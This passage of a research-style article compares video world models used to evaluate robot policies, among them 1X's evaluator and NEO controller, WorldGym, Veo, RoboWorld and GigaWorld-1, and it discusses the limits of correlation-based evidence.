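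Policy A is better by 15 points, but B scores 13 points higher in the model. This could happen if A tends to fail in obvious ways, such as knocking the mug over, while B closes its gripper slightly too early and the model shows the mug rising anyway. More simulated attempts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Since the real gap of 15 points shrinks to 6, the ranking flips if the model overrates the worse policy by more than 6 points.

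Such uneven errors are a realistic worry, since *GigaWorld-1* found that world models overestimate success on some subtasks and underestimate it on others. A model can also predict success rates well and still make errors about the failures themselves, as *WorldFailBench* (2026) found even for the model that tracked success rates best. To support its 90% figure, 1X would have to publish the error rates for each policy separately, or count how often the evaluator picked the policy that won in its real trials.

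### Unfamiliar objects, walking and harm

1X says that the evaluator performs poorly on objects that weren't in its training data, such as a house plant. This limits one of the uses 1X most wants, which is to save scenes where a robot failed and test every later policy on them. 1X gives the example of a robot that fails to make coffee in a customer's home because it has never encountered that brand of machine. The machine is likely to be new to the evaluator too, so 1X may first need recordings of robots handling it.

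The model also can't account for objects outside its starting frames. In one of 1X's comparisons, the real robot reached a mug that the starting frames hadn't shown, while in the prediction the gripper followed the same path and closed on nothing. When the robot walks, each predicted step puts its lower body slightly in the wrong place, and the errors add up, so 1X doesn't consider the model suitable for long journeys through a home.

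None of the tests measured harm. The label +1 means that the robot completed the task, so a policy that knocks a glass onto the floor while putting the mug in the sink would get the same label as one that does no damage. 1X writes that it needs high confidence that policies are safe before customers use them, but an evaluator whose training labels record only task success can't provide that confidence.

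### From evaluator to robot controller

On 12 January 2026, 1X presented a world model that controls NEO. It takes a written instruction, generates a video of NEO carrying it out, and works out the movements from the video, whereas the 2025 evaluator predicts video from movements. The new model is therefore a policy itself and needs testing like any other policy.

The controller starts with a single camera frame and an instruction such as "pull tissue". A video model with 14 billion parameters generates the next five seconds of video. Another network, called an *inverse dynamics model*, then compares frames eight apart and infers which movements would lead from the earlier frame to the later one. It does this several times with different random starting values and averages the results to make the motion smooth. NEO then performs the movements.

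Generating video first is meant to reduce the amount of robot data needed. Many robot policies are vision-language-action models, which go directly from a picture and an instruction to movements. According to 1X, these models need tens of thousands of hours of costly robot data to learn tasks people find simple. The video model had already learned from web video how people handle objects, and NEO's body is similar enough to a human's to copy much of it. 1X trained the model further on 900 hours of first-person video of people and 70 hours of NEO data, almost all of which showed NEO picking things up and putting them down. The inverse dynamics model used 400 hours of robot data, including random movements, because it only has to learn how NEO's movements look.

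1X tested eight tasks on the real robot, 30 times each. NEO had some success with six of them, including ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door, but never managed to draw a smiley face or pour cereal. Thirty attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, so a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026) quotes Daniel Ho of 1X as saying that the system can "turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". NEO will attempt anything it is prompted to do, but the two tasks it never completed show that an attempt may have little chance of success.

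To find out which parts of the training helped, 1X also removed some of them and ran each version 30 times per task. Only the version trained with both the human video and more detailed captions ever scrubbed a dish successfully. All versions did about equally well at grabbing a bag of chips, the one task close to the robot data. These trials used one robot in one setting, but unlike the Arcade trials, they weren't blind.

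The controller's videos, like the evaluator's, can be too optimistic. NEO may reach too far or not far enough even when the video shows a success, which 1X attributes to the model representing depth poorly. When 1X generated eight videos of the "pull tissue" task and had NEO perform the best one, the success rate was 45%, up from 30% with a single video. 1X doesn't give the number of attempts. With 20 attempts each, the results would be nine successes and six, a difference that could easily be chance.

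Even if the gain is real, it is much smaller than ideal selection would produce. If each video independently had a 30% chance of working and the selection always found one that worked, the best of eight would succeed 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% of the time. The actual rate was 45%, so either the videos shared the same faults or nobody could tell by looking which ones would work. 1X found that a visibly bad video almost never leads to success. A good-looking video is much weaker evidence that the robot will succeed, which is a reason for caution about any evaluator that judges policies by predicted images.

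The system is also slow. Generating the video takes 11 seconds on several graphics processors, and extracting the movements takes another second, so NEO waits 12 seconds for five seconds of action. A chore with one minute of movement would take almost three and a half minutes if NEO didn't compute the next plan while moving. NEO also doesn't revise a plan while carrying it out, so if a mug slips after one second, the arm continues the planned movement for the remaining four. 1X says longer tasks will need a system that checks the scene and replans.

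1X doesn't report using the 2025 evaluator on the controller. To choose between versions of the video model, it compared the movements extracted from generated videos with those in real recordings, and it measured success on the robot itself.

### The World Model Lab

Jang left the company nine days after the controller's release. In *leaving 1x* (2026), he described video models as the "magical object" that 1X had bet on, because they generalise surprisingly well to what a robot needs to learn. 1X has since committed further to video models, opening its World Model Lab on 4 June 2026 under Sam Sinha, a founding research scientist at the video-generation company Luma AI.

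The lab takes a different approach from the January controller, which added a small amount of robot data to a model already trained on other video. 1X presented the small amount as an advantage. The lab's premise is that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem" and that training should include robot data from the start. In *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab*, Koetsier reports that Sinha calls adding it at the end "fundamentally broken". The announcement included no experiment comparing the two methods, and training a large video model from scratch costs far more than adapting one.

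The plan depends on NEO robots sending back a lot of data from real use. In June, 1X said that its factory was running and that it was no longer limited by the number of robots. In July it showed new hands for NEO with touch sensing and force control. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, cautioned that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still described NEO as "upcoming", with home deliveries promised by the end of the year. Some 1X employees were already using detached NEO heads at home to control their televisions.

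## How does 1X's work compare with world models built elsewhere?

Unlike 1X, several other groups have published correlation coefficients between their evaluators' results and real performance. The best range from about 0.85 to 0.99, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Learned simulators can therefore track real performance well, though most of this evidence comes from fixed-base robot arms rather than humanoids walking around a home.

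### Simulators that judge policies

WorldGym is close to the loop that 1X sketched in 2024. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes an early version, which used a video model trained on public recordings from nine kinds of robot and on data from a conventional simulator. OpenAI's GPT-4o classifies each simulated attempt as a success or failure from frames of the video. In the team's comparison with the conventional simulator, the video model ranked policies in the right order but scored unfamiliar policies too high and the policy that had supplied training data too low. Both errors favor a new policy over the old one whose recordings trained the model, which is a problem because developers usually want to compare those two.

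In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reported success rates that "highly correlate" with those of real robots. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which repeated the comparison with three policies, the real rates for 17 tasks came from earlier published trials. The repeat also revealed a problem with automatic judges. On 48 videos of real robots, with no world model involved, the judge mistook six of the 24 failures for successes and made no other errors.

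*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) fine-tunes Veo 2, a general text-to-video model, to follow a sequence of robot poses. The team used the model to compare eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with people judging each eight-second video. The predicted success rates ranked the versions accurately but were too low, whereas 1X's model overestimated success when trained without examples of failure.

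The team also used an image editor to add a cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the starting image, then recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the team's best policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across four kinds of change. With only four points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

Editing also let the team look for harmful behavior, which 1X's tests did not measure. In one simulated scene, the robot is told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touches a person's hand. In another, it closes a laptop on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the team staged both scenes with props. These examples show that the simulator can reveal some dangers before a robot causes them, but not how many it misses.

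A narrow simulator needs little data. For *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) recorded about 600 short episodes of play for each task, a little over three hours of video that took one person about six hours to collect. Their models run at 15 frames a second on a gaming graphics card and stay stable for more than ten minutes. The team took four kinds of policy at different stages of training and tested them on grasping a mug, pushing a block, routing a rope and sweeping up a pile. The correlation between predicted and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across the four tasks, and the predictions were slightly too high on three of them. All the starting positions resembled the training data, so the results don't show how such a model would handle unfamiliar objects.

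Wang and colleagues also used their simulator to train policies, which Monas and Jang had left for future work. The policies learned from 100 demonstrations of a task, which people recorded by steering the simulated robot. One policy design averaged 88% with simulated demonstrations and 90% with real ones, and another scored 76% and 74%, respectively. A third, π0.5, did clearly worse with simulated data, scoring 73% compared with 89%.

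The highest correlation comes from Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*. They trained a video model with 1.3 billion parameters on DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings, and ran eight policies inside it for 30 seconds at a time. They then compared the scores with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real trials on the same type of robot. After 4,186 simulated attempts, the correlation was 0.989. The whole comparison took 100 hours of computing on an H100 chip. (The abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, calls the system WorldArena. An unrelated benchmark for video models has the same name.)

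Part of the improvement came from the scoring. If the world model makes a mug vanish, a judge that can only answer yes or no will count that as the policy's failure. Jeon and colleagues had their judge score progress from zero to five, using the fixed cameras to assess progress and the wrist camera to spot the world model's errors. With yes-or-no scoring, the rank correlation, which considers only the order of the policies, fell from 0.970 to 0.922. For eight policies, that is roughly a change from one neighbouring pair in the wrong order to three.

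The other part was a training method called Step Forcing, which limits the build-up of errors over a long video. Revontuli had tried to do this by mixing the model's predictions into its training, with little effect, and Jeon and colleagues offer a possible explanation. If a mug slips in the model's prediction but the gripper lifts it in the recording, training on that combination teaches the model that an empty gripper can lift a mug. Step Forcing adds noise to the recorded frames and lets the model clean them for only one step, so the frames contain the model's typical flaws but stay close to what happened. Sometimes it skips that step.

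### What a high correlation can hide

Results vary greatly from model to model. On the same 12 combinations of policy and task, *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation between real and predicted success rates of 0.95 for its own model, 0.67 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, another model for robot arms. It also reports that the best-fit line for the predicted rate y against the real rate x, both in per cent, is y = 0.82x + 10.5 when the training data includes failures from other robots and y = 0.76x + 18.4 when it doesn't.

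If the model's error rates are the same for every policy, they can be read from these lines. At x = 0 every attempt is a real failure, so the model mistakes about 18% of failures for successes without the extra data and 11% with it. At x = 100 every attempt is a real success, and the model recognises 94% of them without the extra data and 93% with it. These rates quantify 1X's claim that failures matter. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, because stretching or shifting all the predictions equally doesn't change it. The imaginary evaluator with 70% accuracy, which shrank a real gap of 15 points to six, would have a perfect correlation of 1.

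Combining several tasks in one correlation can be more misleading. In this invented example, the simulator knows which task is hard but prefers the wrong policy on both:

| | A, real | A, predicted | B, real | B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Hard task | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The correlation across the four pairs of numbers is 0.96. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating a separate correlation for each task, and Jeon and colleagues by comparing overall scores.

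The range of policies matters too. If predicted scores equal real scores plus a random error, the correlation is

r = σ / √(σ² + s²),

where σ is the spread of the real scores and s is the typical error. A correlation of 0.989 means that the error is about 15% of the spread. Successive versions of one policy might be only a fifth as far apart as eight policies of different designs. The same error would then lower the correlation to 0.80, and 1X mostly needs to compare versions that are close together.

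*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. *WorldFailBench* used six world models to evaluate four versions of a policy for sweeping up trash and four of a policy for collecting clothes, all on a G1 humanoid. Which model was most accurate depended on the task and the aspect of failure being predicted.

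### What makes an evaluator reliable?

*GigaWorld-1*, a study by GigaAI and Tsinghua University, compared seven video models to find out which properties matter. It uses WMBench, a benchmark of 2,989 recorded attempts at eight tasks. People controlled the robot remotely in about half the attempts, and policies controlled it in the rest, with both successes and failures.

The study pairs about 11,000 to 16,000 complete simulated attempts with real ones, far more than the other studies. The advertised figure of more than 324,000 rollouts counts short segments, 20 to 30 of which make up one attempt. The simulated attempts came from over 100 teams in a public contest. Annotators compared each one with its real counterpart and gave it three points for the right outcome in a convincing video, two for the right outcome with visible flaws, one for the wrong outcome in a convincing video, and zero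 for the wrong outcome with severe flaws.

GigaAI concludes that long-term consistency and following the robot's actions accurately matter more than short-term realism. The clearest evidence is a test in which each model continued a video for 40 seconds. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

| Model | First 8 seconds | Last 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 14.46 | 13.37 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14.35 | 10.09 |
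| Stable Video Diffusion | 14.05 | 6.88 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 13.65 | 12.83 |
| LTX-Video | 13.38 | 12.74 |
| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 19.82 | 17.41 |

In the first eight seconds, the five models without added memory are within 1.1 dB of each other. In the last eight, they are spread across 6.5 dB, and Wan 2.2 has fallen from second to fourth. This is a serious problem for any contest that scores a single early frame, as 1X's sampling stage does. It scores a frame two seconds ahead, before most of this drift has happened. The winner may also be the best at simulating a minute-long chore, but its score is little evidence of that. Scoring a frame at 40 seconds instead would expose drift, but PSNR would then reward blur even more, because the distant future is less certain.

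The memory in the last row keeps the opening frame permanently, along with a record of recent and older events. This helps the model generate a consistent scene with consistent objects.

GigaAI found that the way a model receives the robot's movements affects how well they control the video. Feeding them in through cross-attention, as video models usually take in text, hardly helped. On a scale where 1 means the arm follows the real path exactly, the score was 0.16 both with this method and with no control at all. A method that draws the gripper's planned position into an image and aligns it with the video scored 0.35. However, that method's published scores are identical to those of the small version of the finished GigaWorld-1, which also has memory and broader training data, so the drawn positions may not account for all of the improvement.

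Some of the study's other results fit its conclusion less well. Visual fidelity had the highest correlation with the annotators' scores of any group of automatic metrics, at 0.78, partly because the annotators gave points for convincing video. The correlations for two measures of how steady the picture stays, both about −0.4, are more useful. A frozen video does well on both measures even though it doesn't reflect anything the robot does.

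The study also recommends adding general videos of physical events to robot recordings, because this raised the average of GigaAI's seven metrics from 0.565 to 0.614. Most of the gain came from one of those two measures, the steadiness of colours and textures. On the other six metrics, which GigaAI treats as the core ones, robot recordings alone average 0.619 and the mixture averages 0.612. The experiment therefore gives no real support for this kind of mixture, which 1X's World Model Lab is betting on.

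GigaAI built an evaluator from Wan, using almost 13,000 hours of video. GigaAI advertises a 14.9% improvement over Wan 2.2 in the average of the six core metrics. The improvement over Cosmos-Predict2.5, the strongest rival, is 11.6%. Neither figure measures how often the model picks the better policy. GigaAI also ran policies inside the model on four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket. The predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those from three contest entries, which often overestimated success. But this test compares tasks and their stages, so it could miss the kind of error in the invented example above.

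### The GigaBrain Challenge

Those simulated attempts came from the world-model track of the GigaBrain Challenge 2026, held in connection with CVPR. According to GigaAI's *World Model Track Guide*, teams signed an agreement to get the data, trained a model on the eight tasks, and uploaded videos for attempts the model had not seen. They had three rounds, ending on 14 April, and kept their best score. The scoring measures both video quality and how well the model can replace a real robot when GigaAI's policy supplies the actions.

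The second part is the closest to the evaluation stage that 1X planned. GigaAI recorded the real attempts once and used them to judge every team, which kept the cost down. But 1X meant to ask for a ranking of several policies, while GigaAI's annotators grade one attempt at a time. Grading this way can reward a model that predicts outcomes poorly. If a team's result is the average grade, a model that predicts every outcome correctly in flawed videos gets two points. A model that makes convincing videos but gets half the outcomes wrong may be no better an evaluator than a coin toss, yet it also gets two points, from equal numbers of threes and ones.

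### Driving and the case for conventional simulators

Developers of self-driving cars had the idea of a learned simulator before 1X did. In 2016, comma.ai described one, and Wayve presented the first of its GAIA models in 2023. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* lists policy evaluation among the uses of the later GAIA-3. It also describes OmniDreams, a compromise that generates what the car's sensors would record but leaves traffic and physics to a conventional simulator. This division suits driving, where the car should touch only the road, better than chores, where a robot constantly touches objects.

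The way conventional simulators handle contact is a strong reason to keep them. In a physics engine, a mug doesn't vanish, and a gripper that closes two centimetres short of it doesn't pick it up. The Gemini Robotics Team acknowledges that built-in physics may help with tasks that involve a lot of contact, and reports that its own model struggles with small objects. In one of its videos, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. The team objects to physics engines for much the same reasons as Monas and Jang do.

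Reconstructing scenes from real images removes some of that work. Reconstructed simulations of DROID robots have reached an average correlation of 0.83 with real performance, although the policies first needed extra training on simulated data, which altered them slightly. The learned simulator reached 0.989 on the same type of robot, but the two figures are hard to compare because Jeon and colleagues averaged each policy's score over hundreds of attempts before calculating the correlation, which cancels out much of the random error.

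They object that reconstruction still requires access to the real scene and time to build the simulation, while their model needs only a starting image. 1X could meet those requirements in its own offices with little inconvenience, but doing so in thousands of customers' homes would be a major inconvenience.

| System | Purpose | Data and weights | Evidence from real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X's 2025 evaluator | Judge policies for EVE and NEO | About 100 hours of EVE data and baseline models are public, but not the evaluator | Policy comparisons on one task, correlation "high" |
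| WorldGym | Judge policies from one opening picture | Public training data and code | 17 tasks, success rates "highly correlate" |
| Veo simulator | Judge policies and look for unsafe behaviour | Closed | Eight policy versions ranked accurately on five tasks |
| Interactive World Simulator | Judge policies and produce training data | Open source | 0.85 to 0.99 on four tasks |
| RoboWorld | Judge general-purpose policies | Public training data | 0.989 across eight policies |
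| GigaWorld-1 | Judge policies and compare evaluator designs | Code, weights and data released | Predicted success rates close to real ones on four tasks |
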